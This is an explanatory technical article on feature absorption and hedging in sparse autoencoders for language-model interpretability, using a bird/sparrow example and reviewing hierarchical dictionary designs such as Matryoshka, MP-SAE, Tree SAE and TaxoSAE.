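Suppose that *bird* and *sparrow* have orthogonal directions p and c of length 1. Birds appear in 25% of inputs and sparrows in 5%. Every sparrow is a bird, so the activation vector is p + c for a sparrow, p for any other bird, and zero for everything else. Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, reconstruct all of these inputs perfectly:

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: *bird* latent | Faithful: *sparrow* latent | Absorbing: *bird* latent | Absorbing: *sparrow* latent |
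| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Other bird | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No bird | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the faithful dictionary, the decoder directions are p and c. In the absorbing one, the *bird* latent still has the direction p, but the *sparrow* latent has the direction (p + c)/√2. When the *sparrow* latent fires with strength √2, it adds p + c by itself, so the *bird* latent isn't needed.

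The faithful dictionary has an L0 of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30, and its average sum of strengths is also 0.30. The absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 and an average sum of 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271. Since neither makes any reconstruction error, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss for any positive sparsity penalty.

An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern without any constants:

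*bird* latent = ReLU((p − c)·x)

*sparrow* latent = ReLU(√2 c·x)

For a sparrow, the first line gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives √2. For any other bird, they give 1 and 0. Other weights also work. The forum post *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* describes a specific latent that adds the two features and subtracts 1, so it fires only when both are present.

The absorbing dictionary's *bird* latent detects birds with 100% precision and 80% recall. It never fires on sparrows.

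Chanin and colleagues prove a more general result in an appendix, using a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder is p − δc and the child latent's decoder is c + δp. When the child is present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. If the child is present on a share q of inputs and the parent appears alone on a share r, the average sum of strengths is q(2 − δ) + r. More absorption always lowers this sum, provided that the child ever occurs.

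The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes the sparsity penalty under absorption look slightly smaller than it is (0.25 in the example instead of 0.271). With directions of length 1, the two strengths on a sparrow add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum also falls steadily, from 2 to √2, as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds. L0, however, drops only when δ reaches 1 and the parent latent turns off.

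The proof compares only one family of weights, so it doesn't show that training must end in absorption. Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary give a more general reason to expect it, because a dictionary that meets them can't contain both a faithful parent and a faithful child. Absorption meets the conditions by turning the nested pair into two categories that never overlap, *sparrow* and *bird other than a sparrow*. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one narrow latent covers whatever the others don't.

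These exceptions are limited because a ReLU latent's boundary is flat, so a *bird* latent can't have a hole in the middle of its region. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states this restriction in terms of convex hulls. With many dimensions, though, the latent doesn't need a hole. If sparrows, eagles and owls each have their own orthogonal refinement, an encoder of p − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ excludes all three with a single flat boundary and still fires on every other bird.

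### What happens in toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, still 5% of the time overall, absorption appeared between those two features only. The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives sample strengths from this setup, with the parent latent at 0 and the child latent at 1.42 when both features were present, almost exactly the √2 in the calculation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the parent latent also did not fire when a child feature was present in an ordinary SAE trained on a larger toy hierarchy.

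Absorption can also be incomplete. When the parent's strength varied a little from input to input, the parent latent still fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, but turned off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A single latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to correct the difference. (Grandien and colleagues found a related pattern, soft absorption, in hierarchical dictionaries, where the parent latent weakens as the child latent strengthens.)

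Absorption can also happen when the nesting is imperfect. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both. In the forum post's version, a stronger sparsity penalty turned the parent latent off entirely on those inputs. The child latent then fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone, although its direction included some of the parent's direction. A *wing* latent could go wrong in the same way, by absorbing part of the *bird* direction and then adding it when the text is about aircraft.

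The TopK rule doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, on 12 toy features with an average of two latents active per input. Absorption still occurred, even though BatchTopK has no penalty on latent strengths. When a parent latent turns off, another latent that can reduce the error can fire in its place.

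In absorption, a latent's encoder and decoder weights differ. The parent latent's encoder has a negative component along the child feature that its decoder lacks, and the child latent's decoder has a component along the parent feature that its encoder lacks. Making each latent use the same weights for encoding and decoding might therefore prevent absorption. This worked in the forum post's toy models, although reconstruction was no longer perfect with ten features in nine dimensions. The post didn't test it on a language model.

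Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead use the asymmetry between encoder and decoder to recover the hierarchy, but warn that the two may differ for other reasons. Unlike cosine similarity, the asymmetry has a direction, so it could in principle show which latent is the parent. It still wouldn't distinguish parts from kinds, because a *beak* latent can absorb *bird* just as a *sparrow* latent can.

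### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) looked for absorption in a language model using the same first-letter concepts as in their count of splits. A token's first letter is easy to label correctly, and it forms a simple hierarchy because the token "short" always belongs to the group of tokens that start with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

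None of the dictionaries matched the probes on average. Those with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 had the reverse. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but the best value varied by letter.

One dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81. It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified that token as starting with S and the model could spell it. A second latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead.

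The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other tokens, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

To find out whether the model used this component, the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the wrong letters. They kept the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that any change came from the latent. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent, its effect disappeared. This shows that the small component along the S direction carries the information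 about the letter. The first test alone could have meant only that the model needs information about which word it is spelling.

Ordinary inspection could easily miss this. Someone who looked at the inputs on which the second latent fires would reasonably label it "short", and would have no reason to suspect from that label that it also encodes some of the information the S latent normally encodes.

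### How to count absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a measure called the absorption rate. For each letter, they first find the main latents, allowing for splits such as upper and lower case. They then take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. A token counts as absorbed if one other latent meets two conditions:

- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025
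- removing it hurts the correct letter's score more than removing any other latent does, by a margin of at least 1

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the sparrow example it would be 20%, since the *bird* latent misses a fifth of all birds and the *sparrow* latent accounts for every miss.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that any margin between 0.5 and 3 would work about as well. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only where removing a latent at the word can affect the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, attention has moved information about the letter to the answer's position by about layer 18, so they measured absorption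 only in earlier layers.

They describe a looser version that works in every layer. It replaces the removal test with the share of the probe's direction that a latent l contributes:

(strength of l × decoder direction of l)·d / (x·d)

where d is the probe's direction and x is the activation vector. This version can add up several absorbing latents and allow the main one to fire weakly. It can't show that the model uses the absorbed direction, and both versions need a labelled concept to begin with.

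Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for small Qwen and Llama models and the hundreds in Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. This fits the calculation, since a wider dictionary has separate latents for more of the children, and a stricter limit on active latents increases the reward for turning a parent off. The rate also varied widely between letters. But spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, so these figures may not be good estimates for concepts with less certain boundaries, such as *bird*.

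### The opposite error in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries may absorb less than wide ones, but they have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the concept of feature hedging, where a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

The bird example shows why. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent. If its direction is p, it reconstructs every other bird perfectly and makes a squared error of 1 on each sparrow, an average of 0.05 over all inputs. But the best single direction, with no constant offset, is roughly p + 0.24c, scaled to length 1. It reconstructs every bird as slightly sparrow-like, which adds an error of about 0.05 to each of the other birds but cuts the error on each sparrow to 0.55, so the average falls to 0.038. In a toy model with these same frequencies, a trained one-latent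 SAE learned about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the calculated 0.24.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because sparrows appear only when the latent is already firing. It can help if the second feature also appears alone, because the mixed latent would then fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. Negatively correlated features also cause hedging, but in that case the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

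| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Does the child have its own latent? | yes | no |
| Effect on the parent latent | stops firing on the child | mixes in some of the child's direction |
| Encoder and decoder | change differently | change together |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |

Dorrell reached a similar conclusion from his conditions on what a dictionary can leave unexplained. If labradors appear only when dogs do, any *dog* latent in an optimal dictionary has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are orthogonal.

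To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the enlarged version and the original on the same text. If an old latent's direction includes part of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. Hedging was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. L0 affected hedging much less than width did.

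In one case, a single new latent fired on style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use for linking style sheets and other files. This looks like a parent latent ("rel") losing a component of its child (style sheets).

None of the dictionary sizes tested avoids both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka training requires small groups of latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, which reduces absorption but increases hedging.

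Some papers use the word "absorption" for a different effect. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, it means that a parent's direction replaces those of its children. If k children are present in one activation vector, each with a refinement of length α, k child latents cost kλ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. One parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

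λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

No penalty is high enough to cause this kind of replacement when only one child is present. It needs several children at once, such as an apple, a banana and a pear, so it doesn't explain why a *bird* latent fails to fire when the only child present is a sparrow.

### Making latents consistent across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute absorption to objectives that measure sparsity separately for each input. They prove that both the penalty on summed activation strengths and the TopK rule favor absorption over the faithful dictionary when both reconstruct the input equally well. Neither objective rewards using the same latent for birds across different inputs.

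Their remedy adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, the method finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds a term proportional to

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values counted as zero. ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch.

The 100 inputs in the bird example include 5 sparrows and 20 other birds. The part in brackets is √25 + √5 = 7.24 for the faithful dictionary and √20 + √10 = 7.63 for the absorbing one, so the preference is reversed. Because the *bird* latent already fires on 20 inputs, having it fire on five more adds less than making the *sparrow* latent carry the bird direction as well.

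By itself, this sum wouldn't remove absorption completely. In the example, its lowest value is 7.07, when the *sparrow* latent has absorbed a third of the bird direction. In general, the lowest point is at

1/(√(A/B) + 1)

where A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and B is the same sum for the child's refinement. Jin and colleagues found a median A/B of about 82 in a trained dictionary, which would put the lowest point near 10% absorption. The factor ρ² pushes further, because it reaches zero only when the two directions are at right angles or more. The theoretical guarantee, that more absorption raises the sum, held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs. The exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption to begin with.

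The tests used Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five training runs. The output score measures how closely the model's predictions match its original ones when it runs on the reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises latents for having similar directions.

| Dictionary | Absorption rate | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- |
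| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 6.6% | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 |

The new penalty cut absorption by about two-thirds without harming the output score. Its advantage over OrtSAE is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty reduced the absorption rate from 14.7% to 4.1%. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was only 0.7% without the penalty, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the model or the layer. All these tests again used the first-letter task to measure absorption.

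The results support the remedy more than the diagnosis, because evaluating each input separately allows absorption but doesn't make it inevitable. Matryoshka training also evaluates each input separately, yet it had the lowest absorption rate and only a slightly worse output score. Sharing weights between encoder and decoder also removed absorption in toy models, without any comparison across inputs.

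The penalty can't distinguish a redundant pair of latents from two real features that happen to have similar directions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress some legitimate distinctions. Doubling the penalty's weight lowered absorption further, to 4.3%, but also lowered the output score to 0.952.

### What if the sparrow vector already contains the bird vector?

The discussion so far has assumed that the faithful dictionary is the right one, which is open to objection. If a child's vector is its parent's vector p plus a refinement c, as *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) assumes for "corgi" and "dog", then the model's vector for *sparrow* is p + c. The absorbing latent points in exactly that direction. On this view, it represents sparrows correctly, while the supposedly faithful latent, which points along c, represents only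 what distinguishes sparrows from other birds.

The activations can't show whether a model adds a sparrow refinement c to a general bird feature p, or has one complete vector for sparrows and another for birds in general. Either way, the model produces p + c for a sparrow and p for a generic bird. An SAE receives the same data, so learning the direction p + c isn't evidence for either account. In the toy experiments, SAEs learned the combined direction even though the underlying features were separate and orthogonal.

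I think the objection justifies the *sparrow* latent's direction, but it doesn't justify the *bird* latent firing on only 80% of birds. The objection concerns only the decoder, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. A sparrow is a bird, so a latent labelled "bird" should fire on it, whatever the right vector for a sparrow is.

Suppose the *sparrow* latent in an additive dictionary adds p + c, where p is the bird direction and c is the refinement specific to sparrows. If the *bird* latent also fires at full strength, the reconstruction is 2p + c, which counts the bird direction twice. To avoid this, either the *sparrow* latent must hold only c or the *bird* latent must stay off.

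Which birds a general *bird* latent misses depends on which species have their own latents. If a dictionary has latents for sparrows and owls but not for eagles, its *bird* latent can fire on eagles and miss the other two. A wider dictionary trained on the same model would have different exceptions. These misses might be acceptable if they followed a consistent rule, such as "*bird* fires only when no species is identified".

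The reconstruction of a sparrow still contains the bird direction, so a linear probe would find it there, but only if someone already knows to look for birds.

The missing activations also affect interventions. Setting the *bird* latent to zero does nothing to a sparrow input, because the latent is already at zero. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on another letter's. In the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but some tokens changed completely and others not at all. The researchers don't report how many of the failures came from absorption, but a token like "short" would be hard to change this way because its first-letter latent is already off.

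## Dictionaries designed to hold a hierarchy

An ordinary SAE splits *bird* into species, or turns its *bird* latent off for sparrows, because nothing in its loss discourages this. Several groups have therefore changed the dictionary's loss or architecture so that a parent latent stays active alongside its children. Their designs differ in how much of the hierarchy people specify in advance and how much the dictionary learns during training.

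The idea is older than SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, arranged the entries of a dictionary in a fixed tree and changed the sparsity penalty to match. Their penalty has one term for every node of the tree, which is the length of the vector containing that node's strength and the strengths of everything below it. For *bird* with the single child *sparrow*, and equal weights, it is

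√(bird² + sparrow²) + |sparrow|

In the absorption example, the faithful dictionary codes a sparrow as *bird* 1 and *sparrow* 1, which gives a tree penalty of √2 + 1, or 2.41. The absorbing dictionary codes it as *bird* 0 and *sparrow* 1.41, which gives a higher penalty of 2.83. With the ordinary sum of strengths, the absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, at 1.41 against 2. The tree penalty reverses this order because an active child already adds to its parent's term, so activating the parent as well adds little. The designer specifies the structure of the tree, and training determines what each feature in it represents.

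### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, is one dictionary that has to work at several sizes. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder computes all the latents once, as usual. The decoder then makes several reconstructions. The smallest uses only the first group of latents, and each larger one adds the next group. The loss adds up all their errors:

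‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. (A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing.) The early latents can't rely on the later ones, because the smaller dictionaries don't contain them.

In the bird example, let *bird* be the first latent and *sparrow* the second, with nested sizes of 1 and 2. When the input is a sparrow, the faithful dictionary at size 1 rebuilds the bird direction and leaves a squared error of 1. In the absorbing dictionary, the *bird* latent is off, so size 1 rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. At size 2, both dictionaries rebuild the input perfectly. Since sparrows make up 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average error. It also lowers the average sum of strengths by about 0.079 if the penalty applies at both sizes. The faithful dictionary therefore has the lower loss whenever λ is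 below about 0.63.

The order of the latents now carries some information, unlike in a flat dictionary, where shuffling them changes nothing. If *sparrow* came first in the faithful dictionary, the average error at the smaller size would be 0.25 instead of 0.05, so training favours putting *bird* first. But a latent comes early because it removes a lot of error, and a narrow concept can also do that if it is very common. The order also doesn't show which early latent is the parent of which later one.

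On an artificial tree of features, the parent latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed on when their children were present. Results were similar in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its latent for female names still fired on both.

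The largest test used Gemma-2-2B and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The table compares them with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary at an L0 of 40, and its first two rows use the first-letter task.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka latents also overlap less than ordinary ones. A meta-SAE, which rebuilds the directions of latents from shared components, explained 42% of the variance in those directions for a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for an ordinary one.

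Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction and more hedging, and training them with five nested dictionary sizes takes about 50% longer. They had no clear advantage over other designs on models trained to play chess or Othello, where researchers know the true features of the board.

The researchers can adjust how strongly the loss favours general latents. Weighting each size by the number of latents it added harmed the language model's output less but made absorption worse. Using three sizes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but made the latents harder to explain. The researchers chose five as a compromise between these scores, so the number of levels in the dictionary isn't evidence about the number of levels in the model.

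*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a design that nests the sparsity level instead of the dictionary size. Its SAE reconstructs an input from its few strongest latents, then from larger numbers of them, and adds up the errors. Every latent can be used at every level, so no group of latents has to be general. With levels of one and two latents, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs a sparrow perfectly from one latent, while the faithful dictionary leaves an error of 1 at that level. In this example, nesting the sparsity level rewards absorption, which nesting the dictionary size discourages.

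### Coding what is left over

An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead use matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding that chooses them one at a time. Their MP-SAE starts with a residual r, which is the activation vector minus the constant offset, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction d has the largest dot product with r.
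2. Add that dot product to the latent's strength.
3. Replace r with r − (d·r)d.

Because d has length 1, the new residual is orthogonal to d, so the next latent can explain only what the last one left over. The residual can regain a small component along directions chosen earlier, but in practice it stays nearly orthogonal to them. The loss is the reconstruction error after the last step. The method doesn't need a penalty on strengths because the number of steps limits how many latents can be active.

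For the toy model's sparrow, (3, 2, 1), the algorithm first picks *animal*, leaving (0, 2, 1), then *bird*, leaving (0, 0, 1), and finally *sparrow*. It moves from general to specific here only because the more general features are stronger. If the vector were (3, 1, 2), it would pick *sparrow* before *bird*.

The design suits what Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but directions at the same level can overlap. Conditional orthogonality fits the geometry Park and colleagues describe, provided the *sparrow* direction represents only what *sparrow* adds to its parent concept.

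Choosing latents in sequence doesn't rule out absorption, however, because the outcome depends on which directions the dictionary has learned. In the absorbing dictionary, a sparrow's activation vector has a dot product of 1 with the *bird* direction and 1.41 with the *sparrow* direction. Matching pursuit picks *sparrow*, which leaves no residual, so *bird* doesn't fire.

In a test on artificial data, only MP-SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels, and only when siblings weren't too similar. The data had 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries mixed parents into their children. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but made the directions for siblings negatively correlated, which the true concepts weren't. When siblings became very similar, MP-SAE got the relations within levels wrong before it lost the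 separation between levels.

On four vision models, MP-SAE also explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same L0. The directions in its dictionaries were more similar to one another overall, but the latents it chose for any one input were less similar. Users can change the number of steps after training, because an extra step never increases the error. A TopK dictionary can get worse when users raise k above its training value.

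These results are good for reconstruction but give little evidence about whether the latents form a taxonomy. The real-data tests didn't cover parent-child relations, and on GPT-2 Cao and colleagues later found more absorption in MP-SAEs than in ordinary TopK dictionaries. Costa and colleagues present their design as a way to study hierarchical features rather than as a superior SAE. They warn that greedy selection can miss the best overall combination and may be fragile when the data is noisy. Direct greedy selection is also slow because the encoder must compare the residual with the whole dictionary at every step.

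### Sub-latents behind a gate

Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs don't record which latent is the parent of which. The design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* does, by giving every latent of a TopK dictionary a small dictionary of its own. An activation vector passes through it as follows:

1. The top level keeps its 32 strongest latents.
2. For each of these, a matrix projects the activation vector into a small space with four or eight dimensions.
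3. The latent's own dictionary, with 16 or 64 sub-latents, keeps the single strongest one.
4. Another matrix maps this sub-latent's contribution back to the full space, where the decoder adds it to the parent's.

A corgi thus becomes the *dog* direction plus a refinement for corgis. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂_top‖² + 0.1 × (orthogonality penalty) + 0.001 × (sum of strengths)

where x̂_top is the reconstruction from the top level alone. Without the second term, a parent could serve merely as a switch for its sub-latents. The gate guarantees that a sub-latent never fires without its parent, so the activation coverage of every stored pair is 100%. Keeping only one sub-latent per parent also makes siblings mutually exclusive, which suits the species of a single bird.

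The gate protects a parent only from absorption by its own sub-latents, so a top-level *sparrow* latent can still absorb *bird*. The orthogonality penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the dot product of one top-level latent's encoder with another's decoder, which is already zero in the absorbing dictionary. For example, if p is the bird direction and c is the orthogonal refinement for sparrows, the *bird* encoder is p − c and the *sparrow* decoder is (p + c)/√2. The researchers are unsure whether the penalty makes latents more independent, but they found that it keeps latents from dying.

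The hierarchical dictionary was trained on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B processing Wikipedia text. It reconstructed them better than ordinary TopK dictionaries with the same number of top-level latents. One version with 64 sub-latents per parent matched an ordinary SAE that needed four times the computation. Part of the improvement may come from extra capacity, since 32 active parents can add 32 active sub-latents. Absorption on the first-letter task was lower than in ordinary dictionaries and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

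The top-level latents were also more consistent across languages. For an English text and its French translation, the researchers compared the eight strongest latents at the last token. On average, 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

The hierarchies themselves are more mixed than the comparison of dogs and corgis suggests. These are some of the pairs that the researchers give as examples:

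| Parent | Sub-latent | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| airports | US airport | kind |
| airports | airport size | property |
| airports | the token "airport" | word form |
| marriage | divorce | associated event |
| Bay Area | Stanford | place within an area |

Only the first pair is clearly an is-a relation. Stanford is part of the Bay Area, which is a part-whole relation of the place-in-area kind. The gate requires only that the sub-latent be useful when the parent is active, which is true of all these pairs.

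The extra computation is small because the model runs only 32 of the small dictionaries. With about 16,000 parents and a four-dimensional space for each, the projections add roughly 1.6% to the top-level encoder's computation. A less obvious drawback is that *pet canary* would need one sub-latent under *canary* and another under *pet*, with no link between the two copies.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, March 2026) adapted the same gate for image classifiers that explain their predictions with named concepts. Users of these classifiers can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. The hierarchical SAE had 4,096 top-level latents with 512 sub-latents each, and up to 16 sub-latents of one parent could fire together. Its loss was plain reconstruction error. In principle, each sub-latent could have its own dictionary, and so on to any depth.

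The experiments added two levels below concepts that people had already labelled. In computer-generated pictures of kitchens, for example, the labels covered broad groups such as fruit, and the SAE had to find apples and then red or green apples. The classifier's average AUROC for the new concepts was 0.80 at the first new level and 0.79 at the second. These averages exclude discovered concepts that matched nothing on a prepared list, so they don't show how much of the dictionary was meaningful. Correcting the discovered concepts by hand sometimes lowered the classifier's accuracy. Hill and colleagues didn't test the method on a language model, where nobody supplies labels for the top level.

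### A tree that changes during training

Cao and colleagues introduced the Tree SAE in May 2026, which combines a gate with a Matryoshka-like loss. It divides the latents into two or four layers and gives each latent one parent, which can be any latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always active. A latent counts as active only if its parent is active. In a chain from *animal* to *bird* to *sparrow*, the *sparrow* latent can therefore be active only when the *animal* and *bird* latents are.

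If x̂ₗ is the contribution of layer l, the main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + …

with one term for each layer. The purpose is to keep children from ending up under unrelated parents, which a gate alone would allow. Suppose that a child's true concept is a vector of length 1. If the parent's direction is orthogonal to it, the parent can't reduce the error, and the child has to rebuild the concept alone. The two terms are then 1 and 0. If the parent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept and the child adds the remaining part, the terms are 0.36 and 0. An ordinary loss has only the final term, so it would rate the two cases equally.

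Cao and colleagues give a proof along these lines for one parent and one child. The proof allows the parent to represent the child's concept instead of its own, which would lower the loss further. In a full dictionary, the parent's other inputs counteract this.

A fixed tree would waste latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. Every few thousand steps, the method therefore reassigns dead children, meaning those that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. It gives each possible parent a capacity C, which is the total loss on the inputs where that parent was active. It then works out the best number of children for each parent by handing them out one at a time, always to the parent with the highest value of

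C / (n + 1)

where n is the number of children the parent has so far. If *bird* has a capacity of 90 and *plant* a capacity of 40, the first two children go to *bird*, the next to *plant* and the fourth to *bird*. (Many parliaments allot seats to parties by the same rule, the D'Hondt method.) Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire freely.

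The method assigns each child to a parent with a lot of remaining error, regardless of meaning, and the child then learns whatever reduces that error. A new child of a *bird* latent could become *sparrow*, but it could just as well become *nest* or *wing*.

Most of the tests used GPT-2 small and 24,576 latents. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better, but their latents overlapped slightly more. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they cover different cases. One learned tree separated company names from a more general latent, then divided the companies further.

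The main drawback is dead latents. In a four-layer tree, reassignment cut the share of dead latents to almost zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. But that experiment also used an extra loss term in every layer to revive dead latents. The main experiments applied the term only to the first layer because this improved reconstruction, but it left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the tree's rigid structure and suggest that a softer gate may help. They also report that some of the tree's links still join unrelated concepts.

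### A taxonomy supplied in advance

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) start from a finished taxonomy and train a dictionary to match it. They stack one SAE for each level of the taxonomy, from specific at the bottom to general at the top. The lowest SAE takes as input the language model's activation vector at the end of a question, such as "How many years does a cow typically live?" Each higher SAE takes the reconstruction from the SAE below it.

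Every SAE has a reserved latent, called a slot, for each concept at its level. It also has slots for the other half of the question, such as *typical lifespan*, and 10,000 free latents for everything else. Only the lowest level needs labels. For the others, an alignment loss derives the correct answer from the level below:

1. Convert the strengths of the lower level's slots into probabilities that add up to 1.
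2. For each parent, add up the probabilities of its children.
3. Train the next SAE to give its highest score to the parent with the largest total.

If the lowest SAE assigns probabilities of 0.5 to *cow*, 0.1 to *bat* and 0.4 to *eagle*, these sum to 0.6 for *mammal* and 0.4 for *bird*, so the target is *mammal*. The full loss also includes reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty, a term for the other half of the question, penalties that keep the groups of latents separate, and a term that trains the slots to predict the answer. Without the alignment loss, the method did no better than picking latents at random.

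Guo and colleagues tested it on two taxonomies. One had 18 animals in six classes, such as birds and mammals, under *vertebrate* and *invertebrate*. The other had 18 biographical relations, such as *birth city* and *employer*, in six groups and three broader groups. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small separately on each taxonomy, including questions like "Is a cow a mammal?", until it answered every training question correctly. Each model had therefore learned its taxonomy explicitly before they looked for it.

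The readout tests require the correct slot to be the most active one at its level. The swap tests set one concept's slot to zero, turn on another's, and let the model continue from the edited vector. After a swap from *cow* to *eagle*, the answer to "What covers a cow's body?" should be feathers. Most of the baselines in the table use unsupervised SAEs. For each concept, the researchers chose the SAE latent that best separated it from the others.

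| Test | Biography: TaxoSAE | Biography: best baseline | Animals: TaxoSAE | Animals: best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify a middle-level concept | 69.8% | 61.4% | 47.9% | 22.5% |
| Identify its parent | 92.0% | 60.7% | 86.6% | 64.7% |
| Swap two specific concepts | 84.7% | 81.8% | 43.6% | 40.5% |
| Swap two middle-level concepts | 41.8% | 16.3% | 27.6% | 25.5% |

The readout results were clearly better than the baselines, and they came from questions about middle-level concepts that the SAEs had never trained on. The swap results were weaker, as TaxoSAE had a large advantage only for middle-level biographical concepts. On animals, its advantage for middle-level swaps was about two points, less than the variation between training runs. Turning slots off worked very well, cutting accuracy on a concept's own questions to 0–2% while leaving accuracy on the rest at 91–100%.

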